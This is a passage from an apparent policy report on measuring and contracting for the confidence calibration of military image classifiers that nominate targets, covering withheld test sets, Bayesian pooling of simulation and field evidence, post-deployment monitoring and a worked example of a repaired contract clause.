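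The manual leaves guidance on AI testing methods to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the CDAO had filled three of the ten positions in its responsible AI division by February 2026. The Pentagon has since renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office.

### Public information on test tools and Maven

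The CDAO's main test software program is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* describes it in one line as a source of products for testing models and for making test software reproducible, traceable and mature. The description doesn't mention calibration, so it is unclear whether JATIC includes tools for measuring it. A missing tool would be a minor obstacle, since ECE takes only a few lines of code to compute, but reliably labeled images withheld from vendors are much harder to get.

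In May 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a government-defined benchmark framework and an evaluation harness, which is software that runs models through tests and records the results (Jamison, 2026, *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*). The framework would be a good place to record confidence alongside accuracy.

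No government evaluation of Maven's recognition models on withheld data appears to be public. It is also unclear who is responsible for the platform. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople declined in November to confirm who directs the Maven Smart System program. Pentagon leaders have ordered the platform to become a formal program of record. If that leads to a new test plan, the manual should apply to it, and testers would have to consider each model separately as well as the combined system.

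### Objections to withholding data

Vendors may object that they need the withheld images to improve their classifiers, which is a serious problem when images are scarce and classified. If the government has 50 independent launchers and gives the vendor 25 for training, a perfect score on the other 25 is compatible with an error rate of up to 11.3 percent. A perfect score on all 50 would lower that limit to 5.8 percent, but the classifier may be worse if the government keeps them all for testing. The vendor also can't measure the classifier's calibration by running it on unlabelled images, as the previous section explained.

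The government could release withheld images to the vendor once it has collected replacements. The vendor would get new training data, though later than it wanted, and the test set would still contain only images the vendor had not seen. In the meantime, the tester could describe a failure in general terms, such as "overconfident in snow". That reveals some information about the test set, but a vendor who responds by collecting more snowy images is doing what the buyer wants.

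Replacing the images also helps keep the test set up to date. An army repaints its vehicles, buys new ones and builds better decoys, so images collected in 2024 may not represent the field well two years later. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to list the metrics that need re-evaluation as sensors, data and threats change. But neither old nor new images are much use if their labels are wrong, and a vendor can't point out errors in labels it never sees.

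Wrong labels distort calibration measurements most at high confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 images a confidence of 0.98 and is right on 980, but the analysts mislabelled 3 percent of the images. The classifier will appear to make about 49 mistakes instead of 20. The measured gap between its confidence and its accuracy will be about 0.03, which would fail a contract limit of 0.02 even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Other analysts should re-examine the apparent mistakes before the tester reports them. They should also check a random sample of the apparent successes, because a decoy that fooled both the analyst and the classifier counts as a correct classification.

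The work requires cleared analysts, secure computers and someone to look after the data for years. Testing several vendors on the same images spreads the cost, but it also gives more poor classifiers a chance to pass. If ten poor classifiers each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one passed.

The government's set may also be no larger than the vendor's. Withholding 300 images prevents the vendor from fitting the classifier to them, but it doesn't reduce sampling error, so all the limits in the previous section still apply. But even a small withheld set can reveal an error as large as the Air Force program's.

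## Combining simulation, laboratory and field results into one calibration claim

Few buyers can collect enough withheld field images to check calibration precisely, but many can get thousands of simulated images or laboratory recordings of real vehicles under controlled conditions. Krometis writes in *Integrated Test & Evaluation* that testers have traditionally estimated how a system will behave in operation from tests of a nearly finished version.

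Bayesian statistics can use the earlier results as well. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the classifier's accuracy before the test. They then update it with the test results to get a posterior, which expresses what they should believe afterwards. A power prior is built from earlier results but gives them less weight by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.05, for example, 100 simulated results count as five field results.

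### Power priors in Pentagon-funded research

The Pentagon's operational test office has funded university research on such methods under two contracts, WRT-1070 and WRT-1071, with largely the same team. WRT-1071 covers AI-enabled systems, but its first report, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Acquisition Innovation Research Center, 2023), mentions the normalized power prior only in its list of abbreviations. The method appears in the WRT-1070 report, *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Acquisition Innovation Research Center, 2023).

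The team's main example is the reliability of the Stryker, a family of armoured vehicles. It compared three ways of combining results from developmental tests, which take place while engineers are still working on a system, with results from operational tests under realistic conditions:

- **Hierarchical model.** The tester fits one model to all the data and can build in assumptions, such as lower reliability in operational tests. New data require fitting the whole model again.
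- **Fixed discount.** The posterior from one phase of testing becomes the prior for the next. The tester chooses how much to discount it if the system or its environment has changed.
- **Normalized power prior.** The tester estimates the discount from the data along with the reliability. This takes fewer assumptions but much more computation.

*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's second-year WRT-1071 report, states without giving figures that combining the data helped, but that the priors needed careful and justifiable assumptions.

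The Stryker example involves no classifier or simulation and doesn't address calibration. The 2024 report mentions using Bayesian methods to estimate confidence in the accuracy of AI models, but this refers to the tester's uncertainty about a model, not the confidence the model assigns to its own labels.

In a more relevant part of the WRT-1070 work, the team built a testbed for recognising and tracking people and vehicles. They varied the training data, the network, the camera resolution and whether the test used simulation or video footage. They then used the results to build "meta-models", which predict how the error rate changes with such conditions. A tester could build the same kind of model to predict the gap between confidence and accuracy.

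### One classifier, three sources of evidence

Suppose, in an invented example, that a classifier labels many objects with a confidence of about 0.95. It is right on 950 of 1,000 in simulation, 180 of 200 in the laboratory and 16 of 20 in the field. If a is the weight on simulation and b the weight on the laboratory, the estimated accuracy in the field is

mean accuracy = (1 + 16 + 950a + 180b) / (2 + 20 + 1,000a + 200b)

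The 1 and the 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. It has the same effect as adding one right label and one wrong one.

| Weight on simulation | Weight on laboratory | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Chance that accuracy is at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 16% |
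| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 96% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.92 to 0.95 | over 99.9% |

The same 1,220 results give an estimated overconfidence of 0.18, 0.05 or 0.01, depending on the weights. If the contract allowed at most 0.02, the classifier would fail with the weights in the first four rows of the table and pass with full pooling, where both weights are 1.

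Full pooling also makes the field test almost pointless. If all 20 field labels had been wrong, the estimate would still have been 0.93. With weights of 0.05 and 0.25, it would have fallen to 0.77.

The field results also conflict with the simulation. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.95 would label 16 or fewer of 20 cases correctly only 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if its accuracy were 0.90, as in the laboratory. The tester should report such a conflict separately, because the pooled average hides it.

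Pooling makes sense only for results with the same label and the same stated confidence. If half the simulated vehicles are launchers but only 1 in 100 field vehicles is, the tester also has to apply the base-rate correction before pooling, because discounting the simulated results won't fix the mismatch.

### How to justify the discount

A weight is easier to judge once the tester translates it into a difference in accuracy. For a large set of simulated results,

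typical difference between simulation and field ≈ √(p(1 − p) / (a × n))

where p is the simulated accuracy and n the number of simulated results. With p at 0.95, n at 1,000 and a at 0.05, the typical difference is 0.03. A tester who chooses that weight is claiming that the simulator usually predicts field accuracy to within about 3 percentage points.

The tester can check this claim against earlier classifiers that have both kinds of result. In the radar study by Camus and colleagues, single networks were 7 points more accurate on simulated images than on measured ones. A typical difference of 7 points corresponds to a weight of only about 0.01, which would lower the estimate in the example from 0.90 to 0.87. Although better than a guess, one study of overall accuracy is weak evidence for labels at 0.95.

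Past results may also persuade people who would reject a weight based on judgement. Griffiths and Thompson (2014), in *A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations*, noted that the Army's independent evaluator did not trust "expert opinion" in acquisition, and that many new systems are upgrades of ones the Army has already tested. For a classifier, the obvious comparison is its previous version.

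Researchers have also tried to derive from first principles when one test can stand in for another. *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis et al., 2022) describes progress towards a framework for judging whether tests of a learning system are equivalent. The Pentagon-sponsored Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2025) outlines a project that applies this idea to an object detector and relates a simulated drone, a surrogate drone and the fielded drone to one another.

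However the weights are chosen, the tester should fix them before seeing the field results. Otherwise a vendor can try several pairs of weights and report one that passes. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, the operational test office's guidance, requires the test plan to state how prior information will enter the evaluation. It also rules out priors so informative that testers would learn almost nothing from the operational data, which includes full pooling in this example.

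The normalized power prior estimates the weight, but the tester must still choose a prior for it. Suppose the tester uses only the simulated and field results and treats every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. A weight of about 0.006, which counts the 1,000 simulated results as six, fits the field results best, about seven times as well as a weight of 1.

But twenty field results are too few to rule out much larger weights. The test lowers the average weight only from 0.5 to about 0.4, and the estimated accuracy is 0.92. This estimate still depends heavily on the starting assumption that all weights were equally likely.

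A discount also can't correct a simulator whose results are always too high, because any weight above zero still pulls the estimate towards 0.95. If earlier classifiers lost 7 points on average when they moved from simulation to the field, the tester should centre the prior near 0.88 instead. The tester can do something similar in the hierarchical model by assuming worse results in operational tests.

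The report can also give the simulation weight at which the verdict changes. With the laboratory weight at 0.25, the classifier meets a limit of 0.02 on overconfidence only if the simulation weight is at least 0.25. Using that weight would mean trusting the simulator to predict field accuracy to within about 1.4 points, which a buyer can judge without knowing what a power prior is.

### Simulation and conditions nobody has tested

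The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams that test AI systems during development. It recommends using simulation to "complement and improve live testing". It also calls for a "digital thread", a continuous record of the core tests that testers need to validate and accredit their simulations. Validation checks how well a simulation represents the real world, and accreditation is official acceptance of it for a particular use. The Department plans to cover data and model validation in more detail in later editions.

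The guidebook also gives reasons to be cautious about generalising from any test of an AI system. Small changes in the input can change the output, and the output depends in complex ways on the training data. A simulated image that looks right to an engineer may therefore differ from a real one in a way that changes the network's output.

Testers can validate a simulator only where they have live results to compare with it. Suppose simulated and measured accuracy agree within 2 points in desert and grassland, but nobody has field images from snow. The agreement shows that the simulator handles sand and grass, but it gives little information about snow, which may reflect light or radar in ways the simulator omits.

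A power prior doesn't reveal this problem. If the tester has 1,000 simulated snow images with 950 correct labels, gives them a weight of 0.05 and has no field results, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.98. Those figures rest entirely on a weight that nobody has checked for snow, though a reader could mistake them for a measurement. The tester should report snow as untested and leave it out of the claim.

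Even where live results exist, it can be hard to tell why a simulation disagrees with them. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found in its literature review that testers struggle to separate errors in a simulation from uncertainty about its inputs. A simulated launcher may produce the wrong radar image because the software simplifies the physics or because nobody knows what the launcher is made of, and a better simulator would fix only the first problem.

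### Stating the claim as an assurance argument

The pooled estimate depends on many choices, so the buyer needs to see them next to the result. An assurance argument is one way to set them out. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes such arguments for military AI. The paper comes from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

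In their framework, the developer states a claim about the system and backs it with a structured argument and a body of evidence. The top claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will do what it should without unacceptable risk throughout its life. More specific claims support it, and calibration could be one of them. The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Define the claims, the evidence each one needs and the way reviewers will judge it. The tester could record the discount here, before any field test.
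2. **Establish.** Assess the system, fix what is wrong and repeat until the responsible people accept the argument.
3. **Maintain.** Monitor the fielded system and reassess it when something changes.

Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no required performance and no rule for weighing tests, simulations, audits and surveys against one another, though they count all of these as "assessments". They also let developers set the criteria by which others express confidence in the system. For calibration, the buyer should set the criteria, since a vendor could otherwise choose both the limit and the weights. The repeated assessments also need fresh field images, for the same reason as the repeated submissions in the previous section.

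The framework has no separate place for assumptions or doubts. A calibration claim needs to state both, because the evidence alone doesn't determine whether the classifier is calibrated. The table outlines an argument for the invented example.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For labels with a stated confidence of about 0.95, confidence exceeds accuracy by at most 0.10. This covers the delivered version, in desert and grassland, in summer. |
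| Evidence | 950 of 1,000 labels right in simulation, 180 of 200 in the laboratory and 16 of 20 on withheld field images |
| Argument | With weights of 0.05 and 0.25, fixed before the field test, there is about a 95 percent chance that accuracy is at least 0.85. |
| Assumptions | The simulator is usually within 3 points of the field and the laboratory within 4. The 20 field objects are independent. All three sources have the same mix of vehicles. |
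| Doubts | The field results alone support an accuracy of only 0.62 with the same certainty, and they conflict with the simulation. The evidence includes no decoys. |
| Reasons to withdraw the claim | A retrained or compressed model, a new sensor, or field accuracy clearly below 0.85 |

A vendor would like to make the stronger claim that confidence exceeds accuracy by at most 0.05. That would require an accuracy of at least 0.90, which has only a 50 percent chance according to the table of weights. The layout also lets a sceptic who thinks the simulator is usually off by 7 points change only the assumption about the simulator's error, then recalculate to see how much of the claim still holds.

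A doubt should stay in the argument until new evidence resolves it. More field tests could resolve the conflict with the simulation results, and a deception test would provide the missing evidence on decoys, but more simulated images would do neither.

### Monitoring for drift

Twenty field results leave a lot to learn once the system is in use. Kapusta and colleagues make assurance depend on monitoring after fielding, including monitoring of the algorithm's performance, the operating environment, the system's condition and signs of data drift, a gradual change in the inputs. They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system and whenever an unexpected risk appears, but leave the intervals and alarm levels to each system's assurance plan.

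Without labelled images, software can still track some signs of drift, such as changes in image brightness, sensor noise or the share of predictions with confidence above 0.95. But confidence can hold steady while accuracy falls, as it did in the earlier experiments, so only labelled images can show whether calibration has changed.

A small, regular sample can catch a large decline. Suppose that each month analysts establish the identity of 20 objects, chosen at random from those labelled with about 0.95 confidence, and call for a reassessment if four or more labels are wrong. If the classifier is calibrated, four or more errors will occur by chance about once in five years. If accuracy has dropped to 0.85, the rule has about a 35 percent chance of detecting the drop each month, so the average wait is about three months. That may be too long during a war, in which case the buyer would need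 a larger sample.

The new results also update the pooled estimate. Suppose analysts check 80 more field objects and find that 64 were labeled correctly. With weights of 0.05 and 0.25 on the older evidence, the estimated accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.86. With full pooling it would still be 0.93, because the 1,000 simulated results would still dominate the estimate.

This calculation assumes that the classifier and its surroundings haven't changed. If they have, old field results should count for less too. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommends down-weighting earlier data in such cases to reflect the added uncertainty.

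### Objects that nobody attacked or inspected

It is hard in war to check the true identity of a random sample of classified objects. Forces usually learn what an object was only if they attacked it, inspected it or happened to receive other intelligence about it. Those objects aren't a random sample, so the classifier's accuracy on them can differ greatly from its accuracy on the rest.

Suppose a fielded classifier labels 1,000 objects "launcher", each with a confidence of about 0.95. Forces later confirm what 200 of them are, and 188 are launchers. The accuracy among these 200 is 0.94, close to the stated confidence, but commanders may have chosen them because other intelligence also pointed to a launcher. The accuracy over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.19, if none of the remaining 800 is a launcher, to 0.99, if all of them are. The data can't narrow this range without an assumption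 about the 800.

The buyer can narrow it by following up some of the 800 at random. Suppose analysts choose 80 and find that 60 are launchers. Each of the 80 stands for ten objects, so the estimated number of launchers among the 1,000 is

188 + 10 × 60 = 788

The estimated accuracy is 0.79, plus or minus about 0.07, so the classifier is clearly overconfident. The results from the 200 objects with known identities would not have shown this.

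The method works only if analysts can identify the objects they choose. A launcher may drive away before anyone looks again, and if analysts record every missing vehicle as a mistake, a calibrated classifier could appear overconfident. They should count such objects as unknown and report the accuracy twice, first assuming the classifier was right about all of them and then assuming it was wrong about all of them. If 55 of the 80 objects are launchers, 15 are not and 10 are unknown, the accuracy in the follow-up sample lies between 0.69 and 0.81, before allowing for sampling error.

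An attack can also destroy the evidence of what the target was. Suppose forces attack 100 objects that the classifier labelled "launcher", and analysts can identify the wreckage of 70, of which 63 were launchers. The accuracy among those 70 is 0.90. If the analysts accept the classifier's label for the other 30, the reported accuracy rises to 0.93 without any new information. Analysts should therefore identify wreckage without seeing the classifier's label, and record "unknown" when they can't tell.

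Missed targets are the hardest errors to find. If the classifier labels a launcher "truck, 0.95", nobody has a reason to attack or inspect it, so the mistake may never be recorded. To measure how often this happens, analysts also have to follow up a random sample of objects labelled "truck", most of which will turn out to be trucks.

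## Writing a calibration clause into a defence contract

An assurance argument sets out what a buyer has reason to believe about a system. But the vendor only has to deliver what the contract requires, and there is little public evidence that defence contracts require calibration.

### What buyers ask for now

In April 2024 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, published a framework for testing AI models. It includes the question "Is the estimated uncertainty properly calibrated?" The framework sets no threshold and isn't binding, so a vendor could answer "yes" after measuring a low ECE on images much like its training data.

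The Department of Defense left calibration out of the classifier metrics in its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing. The guidebook recommends accuracy, precision, recall, scores that combine precision and recall, and ROC curves, which plot the share of targets found against the false alarm rate. It mentions log loss, but only for models that predict a quantity. It also discusses "calibrated trust", meaning that operators rely on a system neither too much nor too little, but they can hardly do that without knowing how often its confident labels are right.

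Britain comes closer to a requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers military projects that use AI, including software that recognises objects in surveillance images. It recommends ("should") that models give measures of uncertainty that the people concerned can understand. It requires ("must") project teams to define performance targets and demonstrate them to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

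Neither provision requires calibration, and an uncertainty estimate that is easy to understand can still be wrong. But if a project team made calibration one of its performance targets, the compulsory rule would apply to it. Teams that can't comply with the directive may depart from it after assessing the risk, and its cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state". Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, examine the practical difficulties of applying the directive. Its second part contains guidance and may go further, but it isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion tool developed with the British defence laboratory Dstl.

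NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in November 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry doesn't say whether the standard will cover calibration.

There appears to be no public solicitation or contract that states a calibration figure for a military classifier, though public notices often omit detailed specifications. The nearest equivalent is a research call from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, *BIG-ST BAA (HM0476-23-BAA-0001)* (2024), which seeks a model that answers questions about places using overhead images, ground-level photographs and maps. Each answer should come with a "rigorously determined level of confidence" that shows analysts how far to trust it. The phrase doesn't specify how to check that the level was rigorously determined.

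The US Army's *AI Based ATR (ABA) Technologies for Radar* (2025) asked companies how they recognise targets in SAR images. Its example performance metrics were the probability of detection, the probability of identification and the false alarm rate, none of which compares confidence with accuracy.

Military interest in the subject predates these documents. In February 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for systems that assess their own competence (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019). DARPA's programme description, *CAML* (Competency-Aware Machine Learning), notes that existing systems can't report how likely they are to succeed under specific conditions.

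### Requirements that testers can check

The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to make sure that a requirement is testable in principle and that the test is affordable, and this advice is useful for calibration too. AI is harder to test affordably because it is sensitive to small changes, so testers need more cases. A limit of 0.02 on ECE is testable in principle, but the 300 images in the earlier acceptance test were far too few to check it.

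The Department also warns against comparative requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", which could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. The UK Ministry of Defence, by contrast, accepts performance targets that are "Globally At Least Equivalent" to those of the method the AI replaces. To apply this standard to calibration, someone would have to measure how often human analysts are right when they are 95 percent sure. Stating the required calibration as a number in the contract avoids this problem.

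The contract also determines what testers can see. They may want the training data, the vendor's synthetic images, or a record of how the software reached each decision. Vendors may regard much of this as intellectual property, and the Department of Defense notes that withholding it can make testing longer and more expensive. The department suggests asking for bids with different levels of sharing, so that the buyer can compare the price of access with the savings in testing. Testers should be involved from the buyer's first request for information, because that request shapes what vendors expect to share.

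The contract also has to include recording equipment and software. In some systems the government can't run the model separately from the rest of the product. If such a system displays only a label, and the contract doesn't require a log of confidences, nobody outside the company can measure calibration.

### Repairing a weak clause

A hypothetical clause stating "Confidence shall be calibrated to within 2 percent" could mean that expected calibration error (ECE) is at most 0.02, that the gap in every bin is at most 0.02, or that average confidence is within 0.02 of overall accuracy. A gap of 0.02 matters most near the top of the scale, since a classifier that reports 0.98 confidence but is right only 96 percent of the time makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies.

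"Confidence" is ambiguous too. A system might compute a softmax value for each video frame, rescale it with a temperature, average it over several frames and show the operator a coloured box. The clause should cover the final number for each object, after every correction, because that number sets the colour of the box or goes to the weapon logic.

The clause must also define the population of cases on which calibration will be measured. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the conditions a system is designed for its "operational design domain" and requires testing across all of it, including the boundaries. For a launcher recogniser, the contract could specify the sensor, distances, viewing angles, terrain and season.

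The clause also has to specify the base rate. Suppose 98 percent of confident "launcher" labels are right when 1 vehicle in 10 is a launcher. If only 1 in 100 is a launcher, the base-rate correction lowers that to 82 percent, and a vendor could truthfully report either figure.

A realistic mix of vehicles contains few launchers, so testers may want to add more. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests over-representing rare classes in the data, and the US Department of Defense warns that representative data aren't sufficient for important rare events and may be counterproductive. The contract can allow extra launchers if it also states the base rate that testers must use when calculating the result.

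The draft doesn't name a class or a range of confidence. If the engagement threshold is 0.95, the most important labels are "launcher" labels with confidence of 0.95 or above. Testers should also report results for the other labels and ranges, but a good result on trucks shouldn't compensate for a bad one on launchers.

Choosing the statistic is harder. If confident "launcher" labels have an average confidence of 0.98, a gap of at most 0.02 means an accuracy of at least 96 percent. The tester needs about 480 labels to prove that and still pass a system with a true accuracy of 98 percent about four times in five. Proving an accuracy of at least 95 percent takes about half as many. A floor of 95 percent also matches the threshold, so the repaired clause uses it as the pass mark and requires the tester to report the gap.

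A vendor could meet an accuracy floor simply by lowering the system's confidence on all but the most obvious launchers, or by withholding labels for difficult objects. The clause therefore also needs to set a minimum share of launchers that the system must label correctly with confidence of 0.95 or above.

### Who bears the risk of a small test

The contract has to state whether the vendor must prove that the system meets the requirement or the buyer must prove that it doesn't. Suppose the tester has 60 independent objects that the system labels "launcher" at 0.95 or above. If the vendor must prove that at least 95 percent of such labels are right, the system passes only with no errors. If the buyer must prove that fewer than 95 percent are right, the system passes with up to six errors. Both rules use the usual 5 percent limit on the chance of a false proof.

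| True accuracy | Chance of passing if the vendor must prove 95% | Chance of passing unless the buyer disproves 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 97% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 61% |
| 85% | under 0.01% | 18% |

The first rule has a 70 percent chance of rejecting a system that is 98 percent accurate. The second has a 61 percent chance of accepting a system that is 90 percent accurate, even though that system makes twice as many mistakes as the contract allows. Because each rule favours one party, a contract that only requires testers to "verify" calibration leaves the parties to argue about the burden of proof after they have seen the result.

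Putting the burden of proof on the vendor is more cautious, and it also gives a vendor with a good system a reason to help pay for a larger test. Testing more objects makes a good system less likely to fail by chance. If the buyer carries the burden, a vendor with a poor system has a reason to resist a larger test.

But vendors will charge for the risk they carry. If a good system has only a 30 percent chance of passing, a company may raise its price or decide not to bid. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that many AI suppliers are new to defence, and a small company may be unable to absorb the loss if a good system fails. For a system that only sorts images for human review, the buyer could reasonably accept more of the risk. For one that nominates targets, there is a strong reason to require proof from the vendor, because wrong decisions mainly harm civilians, who have no part in the negotiation.

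A contract can allow three verdicts instead of two. The system passes if the test shows that it meets the floor and fails if the test shows that it doesn't. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the buyer can collect more data instead of rejecting a system that may be good.

### The repaired clause

The invented clause below takes the place of the single sentence in the draft.

1. **Output.** "Confidence" means the final number that the delivered system attaches to its label for one object, after all corrections. The system shall log this number for every object, along with the probability of every other label.
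2. **Conditions.** The clause covers images from the delivered sensor at distances of 2 to 8 kilometres, by day, in desert and grassland, from April to October. All results shall apply to areas where 1 vehicle in 10 is a launcher.
3. **Accuracy.** At least 95 percent of the objects that the system labels "launcher" with a confidence of 0.95 or above shall be launchers.
4. **Detection.** The system shall label at least 70 percent of launchers "launcher" with a confidence of 0.95 or above. A launcher without a label counts as missed. The tester shall require a lower 95 percent confidence bound of at least 70 percent.
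5. **Sample.** A government tester shall run the unchanged system on vehicles and sites that the vendor has not used in development. For item 3, the tester shall choose 234 objects at random from those that the system labels "launcher" at 0.95 or above. No vehicle shall count twice.
6. **Verdict on accuracy.** The system passes if at most 5 of the 234 objects are not launchers, and fails if 20 or more are not. If the number is from 6 to 19, the tester shall repeat the test once on 234 new objects, with the same limits.
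7. **Data.** The tester shall keep the images and detailed results from the vendor until the buyer retires them from testing. The vendor shall receive only the verdict.
8. **Reporting.** The tester shall give the buyer the average confidence minus the accuracy for the sampled objects, the error count for confidences from 0.95 to 0.97, and results for every other label. Results on decoys and camouflage shall appear separately.
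9. **Retest.** Approval lapses if the vendor changes the network, its corrections, its compression, the processor or the sensor. It also lapses if a monthly check of 20 randomly chosen "launcher" labels at 0.95 or above finds four or more errors.
10. **Failure.** The buyer shall not use a failed system to nominate targets. The vendor may submit one corrected version and shall pay for a test on new objects. If that version also fails, the buyer may end the contract and recover its payments.
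11. **Inconclusive result.** The buyer shall pay for the second sample. If that is inconclusive too, the buyer may accept the system for sorting images, at a lower price agreed in advance, but not for nominating targets.

The next table shows how the accuracy test would turn out, counting the second sample when the first is inconclusive.

| True accuracy | Pass | Still inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
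| 99% | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 97% | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

This rule allows five errors, whereas the earlier one-sample rule for 234 labels allowed six, because a poor system now has two chances to pass by luck. The corrected version in item 10 adds little to that risk, since the vendor may submit it only after a clear failure. A system with a true accuracy below 95 percent still has less than a 5 percent chance of passing overall.

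The test is expensive. If the system has a true accuracy of 98 percent and labels 80 percent of launchers with enough confidence, the tester needs about 2,900 vehicles, including about 290 launchers, to obtain 234 labels. If the result is inconclusive, those numbers double.

A buyer who can obtain only 50 such labels could lower the floor to 90 percent and allow one error. A system with 98 percent accuracy would then pass 74 percent of the time, and one below 90 percent would pass less than 5 percent of the time. But up to 1 in 10 attacks based on the label alone could be wrongful, and accepting that rate implies treating a wrongful strike as 9 times as bad as a missed target, rather than 19 times. The buyer should decide whether that is acceptable before signing, or keep the label out of the weapon logic.

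The retest rule follows official advice fairly closely, though it may look harsh to a vendor that updates its software every month. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update, and to show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantive change such as a new processor. The buyer could screen minor updates on stored images and test on new vehicles only after larger changes, although each reuse of the images gives the vendor a little more information about them.

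Item 11 also guards against harmful trade-offs between requirements. The Department of Defense describes how better knowledge of an AI system can let a buyer accept a shortfall on one requirement in return for a better result on another. That makes sense for speed and range, but it would be dangerous if a program manager could trade the accuracy of target labels for faster processing.

### Should the contract contain a pass mark?

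The repaired clause sets a pass mark for errors above the threshold but requires only a report on calibration. Some buyers would want to require more, and others less.

One reason to require a calibration figure is that operators use more than one level of confidence. They may attack at 0.95, look again at 0.70 and ignore an object at 0.05. Commanders may also change the threshold when the consequences of error change, and software that combines several sensors uses every value. An accuracy floor at 0.95 gives no assurance about the rest of the scale.

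Calibrated scores would also let operators move between systems. Suppose an operator has learned on one system that nine in ten labels at 0.90 are right, then moves to another company's system, where only seven in ten are. She will trust the new system's labels too much. If both contracts required calibration, she could read both scores the same way, and the buyer could replace a vendor without retraining every operator. This works only if the contracts specify the same kind of population, because labels at 0.90 from two systems calibrated for different base rates will be right at different rates on the same road.

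The drawback is that checking five confidence ranges as strictly as the clause checks one would take at least five times as many labels, and more for each additional class.

Supporters of a bounded error rate would drop the calibration figure because it doesn't bear directly on the decision to attack. A buyer needs to know how often the system will nominate a civilian vehicle as a target, and can count those errors without choosing bins or interpreting the scores as probabilities. A badly calibrated system that ranks objects well can still be useful at the right threshold. If labels scored at 0.99 are right 96 percent of the time, the buyer can set the threshold at 0.99 and ignore the mismatch.

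That argument is convincing for a system with one fixed threshold, but weaker if the threshold may change, because the evidence covers only the old one. It also depends on the confidence staying hidden from the operator, who will probably read "0.99" on the screen as 99 percent, whatever the contract guarantees.

The third option is to require evidence and monitoring but no pass mark. A pass mark fixed years before delivery may be wrong for the conditions the system meets, and the vendor will concentrate on reaching it. The UK Ministry of Defence declines to provide a scale of dependability and leaves the people who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Ministry takes a similar approach in later guidance for industry, asking for evidence about the whole system as well as the model's metrics and treating assurance as a repeated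 cycle instead of a single "tick-box" exercise.

In its strongest form, this approach is strict, because the vendor would have to deliver error counts by label, confidence and condition, and the buyer would pay only when the evidence was complete. A commander could then approve the system for use in desert but not in snow, or for surveillance but not for attack, which a single pass mark wouldn't allow.

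But the UK Ministry of Defence also requires users to withdraw a system in operation if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. If the contract doesn't set those bounds as numbers, the vendor and the buyer can disagree about where they are, and a buyer under pressure to field the system has a reason to judge the evidence adequate. In wartime, analysts may be unable to establish what many of the objects the system classified were, so monitoring may not supply the evidence in time.

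The best choice depends on how the military will use the confidence. A system that only ranks images for human review does not need a pass mark, because an analyst will look at the images anyway. A system that nominates targets needs a limit on errors above the threshold, and monitoring afterwards. A required calibration figure is worth including when several systems share operators or fusion software, and when the vehicles are common enough for testers to find thousands of them.
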